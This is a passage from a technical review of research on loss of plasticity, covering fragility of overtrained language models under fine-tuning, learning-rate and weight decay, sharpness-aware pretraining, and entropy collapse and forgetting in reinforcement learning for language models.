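As a general claim, though, it is too strong. L2 regularisation adds a term to the gradient and contains no randomness, yet it maintained plasticity over 5,000 ImageNet tasks in Dohare and colleagues' own experiment. The abstract of their preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, is more cautious, reporting that L2 regularisation "substantially eased" the loss of plasticity, particularly when combined with random changes to the weights. FIRE and the temporary increases in learning rate also add no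 random variation.

FIRE can't separate exact clones, because its calculation treats identical columns identically. It can only enlarge differences that already exist, so its success suggests that the networks in those experiments still had some diversity, in patterns too weak for ordinary training to use. Random variation is one way to restore diversity, and may be the most reliable over very long series of tasks, but it seems essential only when no diversity is left.

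The part of the claim that holds up is that the gradient of the current task's loss does not preserve plasticity by itself.

### Which causes can arise on fixed data

The table sorts the causes by the reading that fits each best and by whether they need changing data.

| Cause | Reading | Does it need changing data? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead units | Side effect | Not in principle, but the counts come mostly from changing data |
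| Weight growth in normalised layers | Side effect | No |
| Weight growth in a classifier's last layer | Penalty, since smaller weights mean a higher training loss | No |
| Falling rank | Neglect or side effect | No, since neural collapse occurs on fixed data |
| Exact clones and frozen units | Neglect, since no gradient restores what is lost | Not for staying there; for getting there, unknown |
| Loss of curvature | Probably a result of the others | Unknown |
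| Out-of-date averages in Adam | Side effect | Yes, an abrupt change |

In the growing CIFAR-100 experiment, continual backpropagation kept the rank of the network's features high and was also more accurate than plain training, so diverse features did not make the network worse at its current task. Diversity that the current task doesn't need seems to disappear because nothing maintains it, or because gradient descent favours simple solutions.

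The constant-friction robot had dead units, growing weights and falling rank all at once, but its data were not fixed either. Weight growth is the clearest way that truly stable training could cause harm, because it needs only a gradient and a long run. It is also among the easiest causes to reverse, by shrinking the weights or raising the learning rate.

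## Language models: longer pretraining, learning-rate decay and weight decay

Some developers of language models publish copies saved during pretraining, so researchers can fine-tune copies from different stages and compare the results. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that past a certain point, more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse.

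### The same model fine-tuned at different ages

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on every benchmark as pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned saved copies of the model on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Compared with the copy from 2.3 trillion tokens, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining and says it begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens in OLMo-1B.

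"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an effect this small. In this version of AlpacaEval, a larger language model compares each answer with one from a reference copy of the same small model, so the drop means the tested model loses a few more comparisons in every hundred.

The effect also depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining. But after longer pretraining, fine-tuning also did more damage to its scores on text benchmarks, which measure abilities it already had. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the copies with the most pretraining ended up scoring lower than copies with less.

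Under the same conditions, the 7-billion-weight OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The experiment doesn't establish whether the onset depends on this ratio. If it does, the decline would start at about 17 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-weight model.

OLMo-1B's learning rate shrank during pretraining, so the later saved copies had trained for longer and had also spent longer at low learning rates. Springer and colleagues point this out, and they trained a set of smaller models to remove the difference in learning rate.

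### Adding noise to the weights

These models had 15, 30 or 90 million weights and were trained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end, so the models differed in length of training but not in final learning rate. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-weight model had been trained on about 4,300 tokens per weight, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B's.

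In the simplest test, which involved no new task, the team added Gaussian noise to each layer's weights, scaled to the size of those weights at initialisation, and measured perplexity on web text before and after. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, while perplexity without noise fell with training. Together, these trends make perplexity after noise follow a U-shaped curve over training. It falls at first because the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, then rises once the growing fragility outweighs the improvement. With stronger noise, perplexity starts rising earlier.

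Springer and colleagues proved that such a curve can arise in a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Let d be the number of inputs and γ² the variance of the noise. In the idealised case, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the expected loss after the noise by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ² because the network now gets the pattern right. But it also adds 2dγ²σ to the noisy loss, because the noise in each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weights, which were close to zero for this pattern until the network learned it. With d = 10 and γ = 0.2, the term 2dγ² is 0.8. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 2.4, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.2. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.15, even though it lowers the loss without noise by 0.25. In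 this model, the network becomes fragile by learning weak patterns late in training.

### What fine-tuning damaged

Fine-tuning the small models at a fixed learning rate produced the same U shape. The weights moved about equally far whether pretraining had been short or long, so a change of the same size did more damage to the models that had been pretrained longer.

Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task for each 30-million-weight model, as a developer normally would, and showed results for six datasets. Longer pretraining eventually raised perplexity on the original web text after fine-tuning on four of them: mathematics problems, Python code, film reviews, and RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on the new task got worse for two datasets, RTE and TREC, where the task is to classify questions by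 type.

Most of the damage was therefore forgetting, with some loss of performance on new tasks. Even the lower AlpacaEval score may partly reflect forgetting, because a model needs its earlier knowledge to follow instructions well. A smaller learning rate can protect old abilities, but sometimes only by making the model learn less of the new task.

The linear network also predicts forgetting better than it predicts failure to learn. A pattern not learned in pretraining stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, so a network with longer pretraining can fit more of the new task, but its error on the old task can also rise more. Suppose a pattern has strength 0.5 in pretraining and 1.5 in the new task. If the network learned the pattern in pretraining, fine-tuning moves it to 1.5, for a squared error of 1 on the old task, compared with 0.25 if the network never learned it. This can explain why a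 model forgets more, but not the worse results on RTE and TREC.

None of these experiments included a fresh network, so they did not test for loss of plasticity as this report defines it. The decline is relative to copies of the same model that had less training.

### How to measure sharpness

The leading explanation for the fragility is sharpness, or how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. At the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so for a small move Δ the loss on the old data rises by roughly

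½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. A model forgets more if fine-tuning moves its weights further, or if the loss curves more steeply along the way.

Computing the curvature in every direction is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so researchers estimate a summary of it. A common one is the trace of the Hessian H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Researchers can estimate it with Hutchinson's method, which draws a vector z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes zᵀHz, and averages the results over many draws. If H has diagonal entries 3 and 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1, then z = (1, 1) gives 7 and z = (1, −1) gives 3, and their average is the trace, 5. Software can compute each product without constructing H.

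Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction. For large models, they instead add very small random noise to the weights and measure how far the next-token predictions shift. They checked this substitute on a model with 14 million weights, where they could also compute sharpness itself, and the two measures rose and fell together.

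Sharpness in this local sense is only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues found that the loss predicted from the curvature matched the actual loss for tiny changes to the weights, but the actual loss was much higher than predicted for changes as large as those made by fine-tuning.

### Length of training or learning-rate decay

Rofin and colleagues argue that the fragility comes more from the shrinking learning rate than from the number of tokens. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the steepest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η, where steps start to overshoot, and then stay near that value. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000. The rule may not hold exactly for language models, which train with Adam on random batches.

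They estimated sharpness in saved copies of five language models. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, were the most informative because both kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. They also fine-tuned the SmolLM3 copies for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting jumped in the copies saved after the pretraining learning rate began to fall. This suggests that the number of tokens alone doesn't make models fragile, because forgetting should then have grown throughout the constant phase.

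Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is still correlational. Developers often change the data mixture late in training too, so the timing doesn't show which change is responsible. The team's direct test failed to show the effect. They continued training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness followed much the same course in both runs and declined slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it.

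A stronger test is to pretrain models from scratch with and without decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion weights in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. For one model of each size, the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. For six others, it fell to a tenth of its peak or to zero, either gradually or in the last quarter of training. The team then fine-tuned all of them on the same instructions, trying a range of learning rates for each.

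The table compares a constant learning rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. The last column averages scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge) and a test of truthfulness.

| Model and pretraining | Loss after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 0.127 worse | 1.1 points better |
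| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 worse | 0.7 points better |

The constant rate has a consistent but small advantage. In the first row, the six decaying schedules differ by up to a full point, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be chance. In the first two rows, the constant rate also did slightly worse on MMLU than the best decaying schedule.

In another experiment, Yano and colleagues added a middle stage of training on higher-quality data and scored the fine-tuned models on seven tests. Again, the 8-billion-weight model trained without lowering the learning rate had the best average, by about a point. This lead came from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it scored 54.7 and the runner-up scored 47.3. The two models had the same average on the other six tests, and the runner-up was well ahead on AlpacaEval and MMLU. A constant learning rate seems to change what a model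 is good at after fine-tuning as much as how well it adapts.

The 1-billion-weight models trained with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as the one trained without it, and sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). With only seven schedules, though, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

Decay alone can't explain the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues. All of those models ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more fragile. The two findings can be reconciled if sharpening continues while the learning rate is low. Under the schedule in those runs, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last 18 per cent of training. That phase lasts about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest, so a longer run also gives a model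 more time to sharpen. An experiment could separate the effect of more training from that of more time at a low rate by lengthening the constant phase while keeping the decay phase the same, and then doing the reverse. SmolLM3 provides half of this comparison, for a single model.

Longer pretraining may hurt performance after fine-tuning even without learning-rate decay. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-weight models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens scored lower on truthfulness and MMLU than those pretrained on 350 billion, under every schedule, including a constant learning rate. However, the longer runs used batches four times as large, and their validation losses were higher despite the extra training, which suggests that the data differed too.

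The two teams also describe overtrained models in opposite terms. Rofin and colleagues call them more plastic because each update changes them more and they learn and forget faster, while Yano and colleagues call them less adaptable because they end up with lower scores. Much of the disagreement is about whether adapting includes keeping old abilities. Rofin and colleagues mostly track how well a model fits its fine-tuning data, and say they can't advise on how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples.

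Forgetting can still be reduced after pretraining is over. In four models with 1 billion weights, a lower fine-tuning learning rate preserved more general ability than a higher one, even when both reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Some of the fragility therefore appears only when fine-tuning takes large steps.

### Pretraining for a flatter loss

If sharpness causes forgetting, training that reduces sharpness should also reduce forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights. Springer and Goyal are among its authors, so it is a follow-up by largely the same group, not an independent check.

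Their main tool is sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. At each step, the optimiser does the following:

- It moves the weights a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
- It computes the gradient at this worse point.
- It returns to the original weights and applies that gradient there.

In a sharp valley the loss at the worse point is much higher, so the method moves training towards regions where a small change in the weights raises the loss only slightly. It computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

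Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each model with many learning rates and recorded the loss on both the new task and the original text. Because a model that barely changes will barely forget, they compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. For a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on computer code, the loss on the original text rose by 0.5 with ordinary training using AdamW, a variant of Adam, and by 0.1 with SAM, an 80 per cent smaller rise. Of the five datasets, SAM helped least with instruction following, perhaps because its text is closest to the pretraining data.

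The SAM models' advantage grew with longer pretraining. It also held between models with equal loss before fine-tuning, so having learned less can't be the only reason SAM models forget less. This is evidence against the simplest version of the penalty hypothesis, that a low pretraining loss necessarily makes a model fragile. For the same number of tokens, however, the SAM models had a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss, so there may still be a trade-off between flatness and pretraining loss.

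Changing the learning rate alone also helped. A higher peak rate made models forget less for the same amount of new learning, even when that rate was too high to give the lowest pretraining loss. Shortening the decay phase had the same effect. Pretraining loss was lowest when decay took up the last 20 per cent of training, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was best at 5 per cent, the shortest phase the team tried. This is better evidence for the role of decay than the timing in SmolLM3, because the experimenters set the length of the decay phase themselves.

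SAM can also help late in training. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. Using SAM instead of the usual method for this last stage reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 per cent, and reduced the damage from storing the weights at lower precision by 40 per cent. Lowering the precision involves no new learning, so the second result confirms that SAM makes a model sturdier but doesn't show that the model learns better.

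### Weight decay and learning new tasks

Weight decay, unlike learning-rate decay, shrinks the weights. At every update, the optimiser subtracts γλθ from the weights θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ, usually 0.1 in language-model pretraining, sets the strength of the decay. In the previous section's experiments, a similar penalty on large weights kept small image classifiers learning through thousands of tasks.

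Weight decay also determines how long the weights retain the effect of old updates. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update loses half its influence in about 23,000 steps. With λ = 1, this takes about 2,300 steps. The weights are a kind of moving average of past updates, so stronger weight decay makes the network more like a tracking learner with a short memory. Lowering the learning rate lengthens that memory.

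In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026; not the team behind FIRE) pretrained models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six required step-by-step reasoning in areas such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language and common sense, and one trained the model to avoid harmful answers. The table shows the values of λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss and the best average performance on the reasoning tasks.

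| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best weight decay (λ) after fine-tuning was higher than the best for pretraining loss in four of the five cases and equal in the other. The last row shows the clearest conflict. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 to 2.621 and 2.706 as λ went from 0.1 to 0.3 and 1.0, yet the models trained with the two higher values did noticeably better after fine-tuning. However, λ can be too high, as a value of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

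These results bear more directly on new learning than most of the work on overtraining, because Han and colleagues scored the models on the tasks used for fine-tuning. But they did not compare the models with fresh networks, so a higher score could mean that a model's weights were easier to change or that it started with more useful features. They found some support for the second explanation. In models trained with stronger weight decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the network's internal activity, and this went along with better results after fine-tuning.

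Stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting to the pretraining text. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per weight, setting λ = 1 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to. These models adapted better with lower-rank matrices, which is another reason to doubt that falling rank is harmful in itself. However, this is the rank of the weights, while the previous section covered measurements of the units' outputs.

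### Selecting recipes by validation loss

By analogy with evolution, developers who choose training recipes for their low loss may favour models that are harder to retrain. Watts and colleagues say the standard recipe behind OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 uses settings chosen to minimise pretraining loss.

Yano and colleagues set out the problem formally. Developers want the best combination of pretrained model and fine-tuning method, but they pick the model that scores best after pretraining and then look for the best way to fine-tune it. This finds the best combination only if the ranking of the models stays the same after fine-tuning. In their experiment with 8-billion-weight models, the ranking changed. Of the seven learning-rate schedules, the constant rate had the worst validation loss but the best average score after fine-tuning, 55.0. A developer who judged by validation loss would have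 picked a linear decay to zero, which averaged 53.9.

The other experiments show the same conflict. Pretraining loss is lowest when the decay phase takes up 20 per cent of training and, for the longer OLMo-2 run, when weight decay is 0.1. Results after fine-tuning are better with 5 per cent and 0.3. In each case the less adaptable recipe does better on the training distribution, so the penalty reading holds for the choice between recipes, even if it does not hold within any single run.

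Low pretraining loss and adaptability usually go together, which limits the effect of this selection. Han and colleagues found that models with a better pretraining loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. Low loss and adaptability conflict mainly when recipes have similar losses, and for the 4-billion-weight Llama-2 model the same weight decay was best by both criteria. The conflict is also fairly easy to avoid, because fine-tuning every candidate before choosing takes far less compute than pretraining them did. Choosing from small trial runs is riskier, since the best weight decay fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when OLMo-2 trained on seven times as many tokens.

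### Limits of size and scale

The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion weights, and most have 1 billion or fewer. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models, or those with very long pretraining, a lower loss may matter more than plasticity. Their longest runs used 140 tokens per weight, far fewer than the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

Some released models come closer to that figure. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. But the harm probably doesn't begin at a fixed ratio, because it began earlier in the small models when fine-tuning changed the weights more. Light fine-tuning might therefore do no visible harm to a model that heavier fine-tuning would damage.

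None of the experiments included comparison models pretrained for equally long on text whose statistics kept changing, so they don't show whether the stability of the data caused any of the damage. A shrinking learning rate might well sharpen the loss just as much on a changing stream.

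## Reinforcement learning and the loss of exploration

Reinforcement learning under a fixed reward directly penalizes exploration, because every inferior action an agent tries lowers its score. It is less certain how large the effect is and whether an agent that has stopped exploring is also worse at learning something new.

### A policy with two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and A pays Δ more on average. A softmax policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If z is A's logit minus B's, the probability of choosing A is

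p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 the odds are even, and each extra unit of z multiplies the odds on A by e, or about 2.7.

The expected reward is B's reward plus pΔ. It rises with A's logit at the rate p(1 − p)Δ and falls with B's logit at the same rate. Gradient ascent therefore raises one logit and lowers the other, and their difference changes at twice that rate:

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and approaches zero as the policy becomes certain, so learning slows but never stops. Starting from even odds, the solution is z + sinh z = Δt, so the odds are roughly 2Δt to 1 for large t. With Δ = 1, the odds after 1,000 units of time are about 1,985 to 1.

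If B's reward now becomes Δ higher than A's, the right-hand side of the equation changes sign but keeps the same size at each value of z. The policy therefore retraces its path at the same speed and needs another 1,000 units to return to even odds. The averaging learner had the same kind of delay. Compared with always choosing the better action, the agent lost only about 4 in reward while learning to prefer A, but it loses about 996 while returning to even odds.

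An entropy bonus limits how certain the policy can become. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

It is 0.69 for two equally likely actions and zero for a certain choice. If training maximises the expected reward plus βH, the equation becomes

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)(Δ − βz)

Now z stops rising at Δ/β, where the odds are e^(Δ/β), or 148 to 1 for Δ = 1 and β = 0.2. If the reward then flips, the policy returns to even odds within about 45 units of time, however long the stable phase lasted.

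In return, the agent keeps choosing the worse action 0.67 per cent of the time, which loses nearly 7 in reward per thousand units. A single flip after a long stable phase gains the agent many times what it loses this way. If the reward never flips, the agent gains nothing, so a developer who tuned β only for reward under stable conditions would set it to zero.

The bonus also has to suit the size of the reward gap. With the same β and a gap of 2, the odds would rise to about 22,000 to 1, and recovery would again be very slow.

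### Learning from sampled actions

Exact gradient ascent uses the current average reward of both actions, which a real agent doesn't know. At odds of 1,985 to 1, the agent tries the alternative about once in 2,000 choices, and until it does, it has no evidence that the alternative has improved. The bandit lower bound described earlier depends on this lack of evidence. Sampled updates can still point in the right direction on average, but they come as rare, large jumps.

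GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method for language models, illustrates the problem. The model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal.

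In the two-action example, at odds of 1,985 to 1, only about one in 250 groups of eight contains both actions. With the entropy bonus, one in 19 does. Comparing answers only within a group also hides a fall in the favourite action's reward, because all eight rewards fall together and subtracting their average removes the drop. An agent that compared its rewards with a long-run average would detect it.

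### Early experience and resets

An agent can also fail to learn from evidence it already has. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Nikishin and colleagues (2022), describes agents' tendency to overfit to early experience and then learn less from later experience. Their agents stored past experience in a replay buffer and trained on it repeatedly. The researchers addressed the problem by periodically reinitialising part or all of the network while keeping the buffer.

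Resets helped across a wide range of tasks, with either images or simpler measurements as input, and in networks of different depths. On tasks where primacy bias did not seem to be a problem, such as making a simulated cheetah run, performance dropped briefly after a reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. L2 regularisation and dropout did not have the same effect as resets.

Because each reset left the buffer intact, the problem must have been at least partly in the network's weights rather than in missing data. But the new weights also change how the agent behaves, and so what data it collects next. Nikishin and colleagues describe this as a virtuous circle, and it makes the effect of resets on learning hard to separate from their effect on exploration. The improvements were on the original task, so they don't directly show that resets make an agent better at learning a different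 one.

### Entropy collapse in language models

For a language model, each token is an action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code the model wrote. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that, without intervention, entropy consistently dropped sharply early in such training and performance then levelled off.

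According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the experiments covered three training algorithms and eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement.

Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and the score R as

R = −a·e^H + b

with constants a and b for each model. To illustrate, take a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. A model with an entropy of 0.5 then scores 0.47, and when its entropy reaches zero it scores 0.60 and can improve no further. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point, according to Ericsson's summary.

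Entropy falls when already likely tokens have high advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do better than expected. In the two-action example, entropy falls as the policy puts more probability on A, then rises after the flip as the policy returns to even odds. In the language models, likely tokens mostly had higher advantages throughout training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this process can compound, because a model that explores less finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of answers.

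The formula describes runs in which nobody controlled the entropy, so it doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues also tried two ways of slowing the loss. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small share of the tokens that reduce entropy most, and KL-Cov penalises changes to such tokens. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the verl training library, reports that the approach beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4 per cent for one with 32 billion. If models could gain reward only by losing entropy, slowing the loss should not have raised their scores. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) also reports results that complicate a strict trade-off.

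Simpler remedies have a mixed record. According to Ericsson's summary, neither a plain entropy bonus nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked. The two-action example suggests that the bonus may have failed because reward gaps vary from token to token, and a single β cannot suit all of them. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

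### One attempt or many

Low entropy is a problem only if the model has stopped producing answers it might need. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

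A made-up benchmark with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can depend on k:

| Model | Success rate per attempt, problem 1 | Success rate per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but it never solves the second problem, so the base model overtakes it by the eighth attempt.

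Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. As training went on, the trained models solved more problems with a single attempt (pass@1) but fewer within 256 attempts (pass@256).

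A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. Of the 25 such questions that each model solved, the base model had sound reasoning at least once for 24 and the trained model for 23, so guessing was not the main explanation for their success on these questions. Guessing matters even less for code, which has to pass a series of tests.

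The result concerns what frozen models produce, not how well they learn, but it shows how narrowing could hamper later reinforcement learning. Training has no correct answers to reinforce on a problem with a success rate of zero, whereas at a success rate of 2 per cent, about 15 per cent of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer.

### Whether longer training can widen a model's abilities

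Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Two later papers disagree. *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the limits of a model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

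Such an expansion is possible in principle even if a model learns only from its own attempts. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the base model gets each right once in a thousand tries. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the model's success rate on one step to 90 per cent, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,100 attempts, often enough for training to begin to improve the other step.

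Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a new ability. With 256 attempts, a success rate of one in a million looks the same as zero. The example also suggests that the choice of problems matters more than the length of training. More training on problems the model already solves would mainly reinforce its existing answers, whereas adding slightly harder problems keeps rewarding answers that were previously unlikely.

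### Forgetting less than supervised fine-tuning

Models seem to forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. With reinforcement learning, performance on older tasks hardly changed as the models learned the new one. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

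They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task move from those of the original model. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one and the sum runs over the possible answers y.

To test the idea with little compute, the researchers trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and counted any digit label of the right parity as correct. Suppose that for an even digit, the original network gives "2" a probability of 0.4, "4" a probability of 0.1, and all odd labels together 0.5. The network could reach 99 per cent accuracy by changing these probabilities to 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, which roughly keeps the ratio between the even labels. It could also get there by answering "4" almost always,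 with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The divergence from the original is about 1.6 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions like the first because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards its labels, however far they are from those answers. A curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels for supervised training that kept the divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the size of the shift matters more than the training method.

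*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more forgetting in a harder test, which trained a 4-billion-weight vision-language model on five reasoning tasks in turn. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, accuracy averaged 59.3 per cent just after training on each task and 48.5 per cent after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning still lost about half as much accuracy, so the results limit the earlier claim more than they contradict it.

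Many training recipes penalise a model for diverging from an earlier model on the current task's questions. Luo and colleagues argue that this penalty restrains the wrong behaviour, because forgetting depends on how the model's answers to old tasks change. In models of three sizes, the penalty reduced learning on new tasks without consistently improving final accuracy.

A model that remembers old tasks may also fail to learn new ones, as the language models protected by elastic weight consolidation showed. Training can also reduce exploration even when the model stays close to the original. The divergence is often computed in the other direction, KL(π‖π₀). If the original model gives its most common answer 60 per cent of the time and the trained model gives it every time, that divergence is only about 0.5, although the trained model's entropy is zero.

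### Learning a second task

A few experiments in 2026 examined later learning directly. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning from two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. One had trained on a set of worked mathematics solutions for two passes and the other for 32, at the same constant learning rate. The extra supervised training cut the entropy per token, H, from 0.184 to 0.024, which lowered the effective number of choices per token, e^H, from about 1.20 to 1.02.

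The version with more supervised training started slightly ahead but ended up behind, with its average score over eight benchmarks rising from 10.0 to 14.9 while the other version's rose from 9.1 to 17.0. Entropy may not be the cause, because the longer training had also moved some weights very far from their original values. Liu and colleagues repaired the model by averaging its weights with those of the base model and restoring the units most responsible for its overconfidence. It then reached 17.5, but the repair changed both entropy and weights, so this result doesn't show which was responsible. The reinforcement learning also used mathematics, like the supervised training, so it was not really a second task.

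In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues trained 8-billion-weight models on mathematics or physics with reinforcement learning, then switched the training to HoVer-hard, a task in which the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. After mathematics training, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there until the test ended at step 400. After physics training, it reached 19.9 per cent.

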